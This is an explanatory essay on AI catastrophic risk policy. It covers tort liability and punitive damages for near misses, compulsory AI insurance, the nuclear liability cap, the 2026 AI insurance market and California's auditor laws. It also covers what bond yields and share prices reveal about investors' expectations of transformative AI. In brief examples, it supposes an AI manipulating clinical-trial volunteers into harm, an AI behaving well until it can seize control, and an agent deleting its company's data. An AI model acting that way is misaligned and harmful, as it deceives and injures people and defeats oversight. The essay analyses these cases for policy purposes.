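A company can't lose more than it has. Suppose a firm can lose at most $200 billion, and a delay would cost it $5 billion and reduce the chance of an accident by one percentage point. The table shows what the delay is worth to society and to the firm.

| Damage from the accident | Expected gain to society | Expected gain to the firm |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |
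| $1 trillion | $10 billion | $2 billion |
| $10 trillion | $100 billion | $2 billion |

The firm never delays, although in the last two rows it should. Delay would pay off only if the firm had more than $500 billion at stake. Once the damage exceeds $200 billion, the firm also has no financial reason to care how much worse the accident gets. An accident that killed a million people would fall in the last row if courts valued each life at $10 million. After human extinction, nobody could sue. Weil's law review article, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, argues that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes for which victims could not collect compensation.

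Cristian Trout of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up working on insurance for AI, thinks this problem matters less than others. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), he considers a liability of $20 billion, about the most that commercial insurers will cover for one company. He finds that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily pay it, while many smaller developers would go bankrupt. He also doubts that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would behave differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash. He blames carelessness more on racing, on overconfident founders, and on the fact that one developer's safety research also helps its rivals.

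His conclusion depends on the size of the accident. The largest companies have enough to lose in a $20 billion accident, but even a very rich developer may ignore most of the damage from a $1 trillion one.

### Making developers pay for near misses

Weil's remedy is to make developers pay for part of the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. He imagines an AI that runs a clinical trial and, when it can't find enough volunteers honestly, manipulates people into taking a drug with severe side effects. The victims can sue for their injuries. But the case also shows that the developer released an AI that deceives people against its users' wishes, and a more capable one might have done far more damage. Weil would have the court add punitive damages, on top of compensation, for that larger risk.

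In the example of the $1 trillion accident, the firm can pay $200 billion itself, which leaves $800 billion uncovered. If near misses are 100 times as common as the accident, courts could close the gap by adding $8 billion to the damages for each near miss. A delay that makes the accident one percentage point less likely would also prevent one near miss on average. The firm would save an average of $8 billion on near misses and $2 billion on the accident. This $10 billion total equals society's gain, so the firm would delay.

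Punitive damages for near misses only work if near misses are common. If there were only two for every accident, courts would have to charge $400 billion per near miss, twice what the firm can lose. Weil calculates that 1,000 near misses per catastrophe would let punitive damages cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest amount insurers could pay, but that ten would probably be too few to deter the most extreme risks. An AI that behaved well until it could take control would cause no near misses beforehand.

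Developers might also learn to prevent near misses without preventing catastrophes. A filter that stops an AI from lying to trial volunteers may not make it less willing to lie when more is at stake. The reply to this concern in the discussion below *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, a summary of Weil's article, is that punitive damages should depend heavily on how far the precautions against the small harm would also reduce the large one. This test is right in principle, but a court would find it very hard to apply. If one expert witness puts the ratio of near misses to catastrophes at 100 and another at 10,000, the damages they recommend will differ a hundredfold.

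The proposal would also need new law. US courts award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and they have never based them on harm that didn't happen. According to the summary, legislation would be better than court rulings because a legislature can announce the rule before the first accident. Waiting for a case to reach court may take too long if AI improves very fast.

Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung would give liability a smaller role, mostly filling gaps until regulators act. Weil answers in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that liability directly addresses the main problem, the risk that developers impose on others. But he accepts that it can't do everything. Nobody could sue over AI-generated election propaganda, for example. And if a company published research that led its rivals to hurry, the victims of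 a rival's accident couldn't sue that company.

### When insurers make companies safer

Weil also wants developers to carry more insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities. Developers could then train or release a model only if they persuaded an insurer to cover it at a price they could afford.

Suppose a small developer owns $1 billion and has a 1% chance each year of causing $20 billion of damage. It can't lose more than the $1 billion it owns, so its expected loss is $10 million a year, and halving the risk saves it only $5 million. If the law makes it insure the full $20 billion, the premium has to be at least $200 million, and halving the risk saves it $100 million. The developer wouldn't buy this cover voluntarily, because most of it pays for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. The insurance also depends on courts awarding damages, because otherwise the developer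 would have no liability to insure.

Insurance can also make companies more careless, a problem called moral hazard. If the insurer can't see that a developer has halved its risk, it won't lower the premium, and the developer has paid for a precaution that mainly saves the insurer money. Insurance therefore reduces harm only if insurers monitor their customers well enough to outweigh this effect.

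Trout collects evidence on when insurers reduce the risks they cover. They work harder to prevent losses when a few large customers could each cause a huge one, since an inspection costs little compared with a $1 billion claim. Studies of pollution insurance fit this pattern. Cover for frequent small leaks had little benefit and sometimes made pollution worse, but cover for disasters such as oil spills seems to have reduced them. Specialised insurers also reduce risk more than general ones, and mutuals, which their customers own, reduce it most. If five developers owned a mutual equally, each would bear part of the cost of the others' accidents, so each would have a reason to check the others' safety.

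Competition between insurers can weaken their efforts to make developers safer. If one insurer pays to make a developer safer, a rival that paid nothing can offer that developer a lower premium the next year. An insurer with a monopoly keeps more of the benefit. But under negligence law, a monopoly insurer might oppose higher safety standards, because courts judge each developer against common practice in the industry. Strict liability removes that reason to oppose them. It also reduces the gain from legal manoeuvres. Some cyber insurers, for example, have hired lawyers who help clients hide damaging information.

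Insurers can do little about dangers they haven't thought of. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, they usually included terrorism in ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge, and the attacks cost them $32.5 billion. They did better on nuclear accidents, which they knew about but had rarely seen. A 1981 study of their premiums implied that they expected serious damage to a reactor's core once in 400 years of operation, while a government report had estimated once in 20,000. Later accident data favoured the insurers' estimate. AI poses dangers of both kinds, though insurers could look systematically for the ones they have missed.

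Trout would require only the few leading developers to buy insurance, and only for specified catastrophes. Each would need at least about $2 billion of cover from an outside insurer with a strong credit rating. He would forbid them to use captives, which are insurers owned by the business they insure, because a captive has little reason to restrain its owner. He hopes the developers would form a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders, and he would have the government threaten to make insurers provide the cover jointly if the developers didn't. His employer could benefit from more demand for AI insurance, but he also cites cases where insurance failed.

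Even this plan wouldn't change the decision about the $1 trillion accident. With an extra $20 billion of cover, the firm would gain $2.2 billion from delay instead of $2 billion, still less than half of what the delay costs. US property and casualty insurers have a combined surplus of about $1.1 trillion, which has to cover all their risks. Compulsory insurance is better suited to accidents in the billions, although the precautions taken against those may also prevent some larger ones.

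### What the cap on nuclear liability did

The United States faced a similar problem with nuclear power in the 1950s. Electricity companies largely refused to build reactors without affordable insurance, and insurers wouldn't cover the risk. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required reactor operators to carry insurance, capped their liability and provided government support for larger losses. Insurers pooled their money in what became American Nuclear Insurers. The pool employs nuclear engineers, inspects reactors and charges more for those it rates as riskier. Its ratings correlate with government inspectors' findings.

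The cap helped to create the industry, but it removed operators' financial reason to prevent damage above the cap. If the cap were $10 billion, an operator would treat an accident that did $100 billion of damage like one that did $10 billion. Preventing the additional damage depended on regulation, which Congress strengthened in 1974. Weil says that the combination of the cap and the rules almost entirely stifled nuclear development, although nuclear power has proved much safer than coal or gas. The nuclear case shows that insurers can add to strict regulation, but it gives little evidence that they could replace it.

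Weil rejects a cap for AI because it helps to compensate victims but does little to prevent catastrophes. Trout accepts that a cap causes moral hazard, but expects the effect to be small if the cap is high, because beyond some level the threat of further damages hardly makes companies more careful. He may be right about cheap precautions such as better testing, which a developer would take to avoid a $20 billion loss, but he is probably wrong about expensive ones. With a $20 billion cap, the firm in the example would gain only $200 million from the delay that costs it $5 billion.

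### The insurance market in late 2026

Most business insurance policies were written before AI mattered and don't mention it. According to the broker Aon, more than 90% of the AI risks that insurance covers fall under such policies. The industry has begun to write exclusions for AI. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard wording many US insurers use, published optional exclusions for injuries and damage arising from generative AI. National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* reports that the insurer Berkley went further, with an "absolute" exclusion for claims arising from anyone's use or development of AI. AIG has been more cautious, telling regulators that it had no plans to apply its exclusions immediately, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*.

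Insurers worry most about many customers making claims at once. Suppose 10,000 companies each have a 1% chance per year of a $1 million loss. If their losses are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 claims a year and will rarely see more than 130. If they all rely on one model and would all suffer the loss when it fails, the insurer pays nothing in most years and $10 billion in a year when it fails. The average annual payout is the same, but the insurer needs far more money in reserve. An Aon executive told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a single loss of $400 million, but not 10,000 linked claims caused by one AI provider's mistake.

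Some cyber insurers now explicitly cover AI. But Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) warns that a $5 million policy may pay only $500,000 for an AI claim. The policy may pay nothing if a company's own agent deletes its data, because cyber policies are usually written for losses caused by an intruder.

Developers can buy specialised policies too, but these cover only a tiny share of their possible liabilities. Munich Re insures errors by AI models for up to $50 million, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. Insurers that specialise in AI estimate that the largest companies' potential liabilities are tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars, though these insurers benefit if developers are worried. The head of one of them, Testudo, says the biggest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover,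 but nobody sells it.

Small policies can still be useful because insurers often test a model before covering it and can refuse if it does badly. Some people in the industry want the US government to cover the largest losses. Free government cover would have the same drawback as the nuclear cap. The government could reduce the problem by charging riskier developers more, but it would have to estimate the risks that insurers won't price.

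### Private regulators and auditors

In 2023 Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark proposed a market in regulation, in which governments would license private regulators that compete to oversee AI companies. Competition could reward a regulator for finding a cheaper way to detect dangerous behaviour, but it could also reward one for being lenient, since developers would prefer that. The system would depend on the government noticing when a regulator was too lenient and withdrawing its licence. An insurer has more reason to be strict, because it pays when its customer causes an accident, whereas a private regulator could collect its fees either way.

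California has adopted a much weaker arrangement. On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405. One of AB 1405's sponsors said the industry could not be left to "grade its own homework", as CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reports. Despite that headline, Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that no developer has to buy an audit to do business in the state.

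The laws mainly regulate the auditors. From 2029, anyone who audits an AI system's compliance with California law must register with the state and keep their audit reports for at least ten years. Auditors may not review their own earlier work or have a financial interest that could affect their judgement. They can apply for a voluntary state credential as an "independent verification organisation".

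A developer has one reason to pay for an audit, which is that it may reduce the developer's liability if its AI causes harm. This could reward careful companies, but it also makes audit quality very important. If a developer can pass a weak audit for $1 million and cut its expected damages by $50 million, it has less reason to spend $40 million making the model safer.

On 18 September Newsom ordered officials to bring some of the deadlines forward by about a year. His order also raised the possibility of placing verification organisations inside leading AI companies, where they could see models before release.

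## What interest rates and share prices say about advanced AI

Bond investors can't inspect unreleased models, but they lend money for up to 30 years and lose money if they misjudge how AI will affect the economy in that time. Prices can guide the transition to advanced AI only if investors anticipate it. For example, a power company deciding whether to build a plant that will run for 30 years compares the plant's returns with the long-term interest rate. If investors haven't factored AI into that rate, the company could easily build too much or too little.

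In January 2023 Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that long-term interest rates were too low for investors to be expecting transformative AI soon. They defined transformative AI as AI that either makes the economy grow by at least 30% a year or causes human extinction.

### Why boom and doom both raise interest rates

Their argument concerns the real interest rate, which is the interest rate after subtracting expected inflation. A standard formula for it is

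r ≈ ρ + γg + p

where r is the real rate, ρ is people's impatience, g is the expected yearly growth of consumption, γ measures how fast extra consumption loses value as people get richer, and p is the yearly chance of extinction.

Suppose a friend asks Maria to lend him $100 for a year, and she expects to consume 10% more next year than now. If γ is 1, a dollar will be worth about a tenth less to her next year, so she needs $110 back to be as well off as if she hadn't lent the money. Impatience of 1% brings this to $111. If there is also a 2% chance that nobody will be alive to repay her or enjoy the money, she needs about $113.

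With ρ at 1%, γ at 1 and no risk of extinction, raising growth from 2% to 10% raises the real interest rate from 3% to 11%. An 8% yearly chance of extinction with growth still at 2% would also give 11%. In both cases people have less reason to save, so borrowers have to offer higher rates.

Uncertainty about growth lowers interest rates. Suppose Maria's consumption is equally likely to rise by 40% or fall by 20%. Average growth is still 10%, but the rate at which she would lend drops from 11% to about 3%. A dollar matters most to her if she becomes poorer, so she saves as a precaution. A boom in which many people fear for their jobs could therefore produce the same interest rate as ordinary growth.

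### What low rates implied in 2023

The American 30-year real rate was 1.6% at the end of 2022. In autumn 2021, the British government sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a rate of −2.4%. Chow and colleagues calculated how much higher the 30-year rate would be if investors believed various forecasts about transformative AI. In their model, consumption grows by 1.8% a year until transformative AI arrives, when there is a 15% chance of extinction and an 85% chance that growth jumps to 30% a year.

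| Chance of transformative AI | Increase in the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 45% by 2043 | about 3 points |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 points |
| 50% by 2027 | 13 points |

The model gives a rate of 2.8% even with no chance of transformative AI, which is above the actual 1.6%. Chow and colleagues therefore rely on the increases it predicts rather than on the level. They concluded that investors put very low odds on transformative AI within ten years and fairly low odds on it within 30 to 50. If investors were wrong, anyone who bet on higher rates could share in profits of roughly $1 trillion.

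They also checked whether interest rates rise with expected growth. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher rates on inflation-linked bonds tended to come before faster growth. Many of these observations cover overlapping years, so they are weaker evidence than the same number of independent observations would be. In a longer paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023), they found the same link using surveys of growth expectations and inflation forecasts from 89 countries.

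The evidence on extinction is less direct. When a new AIDS treatment in Malawi raised life expectancy, people saved more and spent more on education. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These findings support the idea that people save less when they expect to die sooner, but they don't show what happens to interest rates when everyone faces the same danger.

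Chow and colleagues revised their paper in June 2026. According to *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025), the revised version still holds that faster growth and extinction risk both raise real interest rates. But an appendix lists models in which rates could stay flat or fall as growth expectations rise, for instance because people don't look far ahead or because growth brings new kinds of goods.

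Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) similarly objects that different kinds of economic growth can affect saving differently. The formula assumes that extra money matters less to people as they get richer. But someone who expects AI to invent a $500,000 treatment that adds ten years to her life has good reason to save more.

### The rise in rates since 2022

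On 31 March 2026 the 30-year real rate was 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years, according to the Mercatus Center interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026). If AI explained the whole increase in the rate since 2022, the chance of transformative AI by 2043 would be about 20%, according to the table.

However, rates probably rose mostly for other reasons. Halperin attributes most of the rise to central banks' fight against inflation. He adds that AI companies are probably also pushing rates up by borrowing to build data centres, citing a Meta bond of about $27 billion. Such borrowing can raise rates even if lenders expect nothing unusual from AI. In *Russell's Teapot*, Storm (2026) regards the AI boom as a bubble and blames higher interest rates on tariffs, the Iran war and energy costs.

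Halperin still thinks interest rates would be far higher if investors expected growth of 10% or more soon. But he admits it would be hard to tell from rates whether they expect 5% growth instead of the usual 2% or 3%. Growth of 5% would be faster than in the internet boom of the late 1990s, so AI could transform many industries without a clear sign in bond prices beforehand.

### Bond yields around model releases

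Because many things affect the level of interest rates, Andrews and Farboodi looked at how rates changed when developers released new models. They used bond yields, the yearly return a buyer gets by holding a bond until it pays out. When investors bid up a bond's price, its yield falls.

The first version of *Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examined AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. US government bond yields fell by an average of more than 0.12 percentage points around a release and stayed lower for at least three weeks. The July 2026 version covers 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025, for models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Yields also fell around these dates, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall began up to three weeks before the release, possibly because some outsiders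 had early access to the models.

Yields move every day, so Andrews and Farboodi tested whether the falls could be coincidence. In one test, they picked random dates in each year 5,000 times and measured how yields changed around them. In the other, they kept the real release dates but shifted the yield data backwards or forwards by up to 199 trading days.

They also divided the releases using Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts. Forecasters moved their median date for general AI closer around the time of 17 releases and further away around the other 13. The table shows how likely results at least as strong would be if releases had no effect on yields, after correcting for the number of bonds tested. Researchers usually look for a figure below 5%.

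| Releases | Random dates, 15 days each side | Random dates, 30 days each side | Shifted yields, 15 days each side | Shifted yields, 30 days each side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3.9% | 13.2% | 8.0% | 15.0% |
| AI seemed closer | 0.7% | 4.0% | 3.0% | 12.0% |
| AI seemed further away | 97.6% | 74.4% | 100% | 100% |

The falls are concentrated around releases that made forecasters expect general AI sooner. The evidence for them is fairly convincing over the shorter period, but much less so over the longer one.

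Thirty dates is a small sample, and other events could explain some of the pattern. GPT-4 came out four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, when investors were rushing to buy safe bonds. When Andrews and Farboodi left out any one, two or three dates, yields still fell around the releases that brought advanced AI closer, but leaving out some combinations made the result statistically insignificant. The result for longer-term bonds held when they controlled for economic surprises, stock market volatility and the tone of the news.

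### Why good news about AI might lower yields

The interest rate formula implies that yields should rise when people expect advanced AI sooner. If the formula is taken literally, falling yields mean that investors became more pessimistic about growth, or thought an extreme outcome (extinction or limitless abundance) had become less likely. Andrews and Farboodi calculate that, with a γ of 2, the average model release would have lowered expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 percentage points.

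Over 30 releases, this adds up to a fall of 1.47 points in growth or 2.93 points in the yearly chance of an extreme outcome. Both are hard to believe. The first would cancel most of the 1.8% growth that Chow and colleagues assume without AI. The second requires investors to have initially put the yearly chance at 2.93% or more, which by itself would have pushed the real rate well above the 1.6% of late 2022. Andrews and Farboodi also find these figures surprisingly large and consider other explanations.

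Average consumption can rise without the people who buy bonds consuming more. A clerk with some savings in government bonds may expect AI to make the economy richer but eliminate her job. She then saves more, and if many people do the same, bond yields fall. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) presents a model by the economist Caleb Maresca in which growth rises from 2% to 11% while the real rate on safe bonds falls to near zero.

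Maresca's earlier work shows that interest rates depend heavily on who gets the gains from AI. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) assumes that people's wealth when AI arrives determines how much of the automated labour they control. The resulting competition for wealth raises one-year interest rates to between 10% and 16%.

Chow and colleagues had anticipated the point about inequality. They argued that 30% growth would be impossible without benefits across the whole economy, but this is doubtful, since companies could grow for a long time by selling mostly to each other. Their better answer is that rich investors influence asset prices more than other people do, so if those investors expect to get much richer, their reluctance to save will still raise rates. In Maresca's model, however, the people who set the price of safe bonds are not the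 ones who get rich from AI.

*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) finds that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open-weight models. Investors may expect open models to spread the gains from AI more widely, or they may have reacted to something else.

Yields could also fall for other reasons while people expect faster growth. If AI mostly enriches wealthy people, who save more of their income, they may put some of the money into bonds. Faster growth could also make it easier for the US government to repay its debts. PIMCO, an asset manager with large investments in bonds, thinks better public finances and precautionary saving may both lower rates. But the cost of insuring against a US default showed no clear pattern around releases, which counts against the public finances explanation.

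The studies therefore give some evidence that investors take AI's economic effects seriously, but not about whether investors expect those effects to be good or bad. They also make low interest rates weaker evidence that AI progress will be slow, because investors could be buying safe bonds out of fear of a transition they think is close.

### Why extinction is hard to price

Suppose a trader is certain that in ten years AI will either kill everyone or make everyone extremely rich, so she bets that bond prices will fall. She gains only if other investors come to agree with her while money still matters. Otherwise, when the bet should pay, she will be either dead or too rich to need the money. An insurer couldn't set a useful price for extinction risk either, because it would never have to pay a claim after extinction.

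She may also go broke while she waits. At a real rate of 1.6%, a bond that pays $100 in 30 years costs $62. She can borrow the bond, sell it and hope to buy it back for less. If the rate soon rises to 4.6%, the bond costs $26 and she makes $36. But if the rate first falls to 0.6%, the bond costs $84 and she is down $22. Her lender may then demand more security, and any clients whose money she manages may leave, so few traders can keep such a bet open for decades.

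Chow and colleagues accept that the bet is risky, but they argue that it makes no money before AI arrives only if investors never recognize the danger. They think this requires AI to take over very suddenly and investors to be remarkably slow. They add that a believer can gain without waiting for others to agree. Someone who sees a 50% chance of extinction next year and can borrow $10 without interest expects to repay only $5 on average, so she should borrow and spend now.

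This is good advice for the borrower, but following it hardly affects the interest rate. If 1,000 believers each borrowed and spent another $1 million, they would use $1 billion of the roughly $30 trillion that the world saves each year. The rate would not move much unless millions of ordinary savers changed their plans. Long-term rates may therefore depend more on what those savers expect than on what the best-informed investors know.

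Chow and colleagues defend markets with examples of impressive forecasts. In 1954, after the United States announced its first hydrogen bomb tests, shares in lithium producers rose by 461%, although the public didn't know that the bombs contained lithium. But investors who guessed right about lithium could sell their shares and enjoy the money, which nobody could do after correctly predicting extinction.

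Even if savers responded perfectly, a serious danger could barely change interest rates. Suppose the yearly chance of extinction rises from 0.1% to 0.2%. Over 30 years, the total risk rises from about 3% to 6%. With a population of eight billion, that is more than 200 million additional expected deaths. Under the formula, the real rate rises by only 0.1 percentage points, about as much as yields moved around a typical model release.

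Expecting extinction also affects bond prices in the same way as expecting limitless abundance, because a bond is worthless to its owner after either. Andrews and Farboodi tested whether these two possibilities together could explain their results by comparing ordinary bonds with inflation-linked bonds that pay out on the same date. A higher chance of either outcome would lower both prices by the same percentage and leave their ratio unchanged. The ratio for long-term bonds did change around AI model releases, so something else must explain at least part of the movement.

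### What the value of AI companies can show

A company's share price depends on the profits that investors expect its owners to receive, adjusted for risk and for how long those profits will take to arrive. Share prices therefore help in judging whether investors expect AI to be profitable. Chow and colleagues note that they are a poor forecast of when transformative AI will arrive, because the prospect of extinction lowers them and the prospect of faster growth can raise or lower them.

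AI can increase what a company is expected to pay investors and still lower the company's value, if it also raises the return they require. A company expected to make a single payment of $100 million ten years from now is worth $61 million today if investors require a return of 5% a year. If AI triples the payment to $300 million but also raises the required return to 20%, the company is worth only $48 million. In Andrews and Farboodi's study, neither the main US share index nor shares in the chip maker Nvidia showed a clear response to model releases.

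An AI company's shares can also be worth more than its expected profits justify, because they partly insure workers against losing their wages. Suppose a share will pay $100 if AI replaces most workers and nothing otherwise, and each outcome is equally likely. A worker might pay more than the expected $50 for this insurance. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) studies this motive. A rising share price can therefore reflect growing fear of AI as well as confidence in the company's profits.

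Companies' investment plans are another sign of what people expect. In *What Investment Data Implies About the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) infer from large technology companies' spending and industry forecasts that expected economic growth is high but very uncertain. This uncertainty could help explain why interest rates haven't risen more. But a company may also spend heavily to take business from its rivals, even if it expects the economy to grow slowly.

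Large profits don't require large benefits to society. Andrews and Farboodi point out that AI companies could earn a lot by replacing workers with AI that costs slightly less, which would add little to growth. Share prices also leave out harm to strangers unless investors expect the company to pay for it. If two developers each expect to earn $10 billion a year, but one also causes $5 billion of damage to people who can't sue, investors who care only about money will value them equally.

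A high valuation also doesn't show that the public will get much of the gain. Suppose an AI system creates $500 billion of value a year after costs. If ten developers compete to sell it, together they might keep $20 billion and leave $480 billion to their customers. A monopolist might keep $300 billion and leave $200 billion. Investors would value the monopolist far more highly than the ten competitors combined, although customers would be $280 billion a year worse off.
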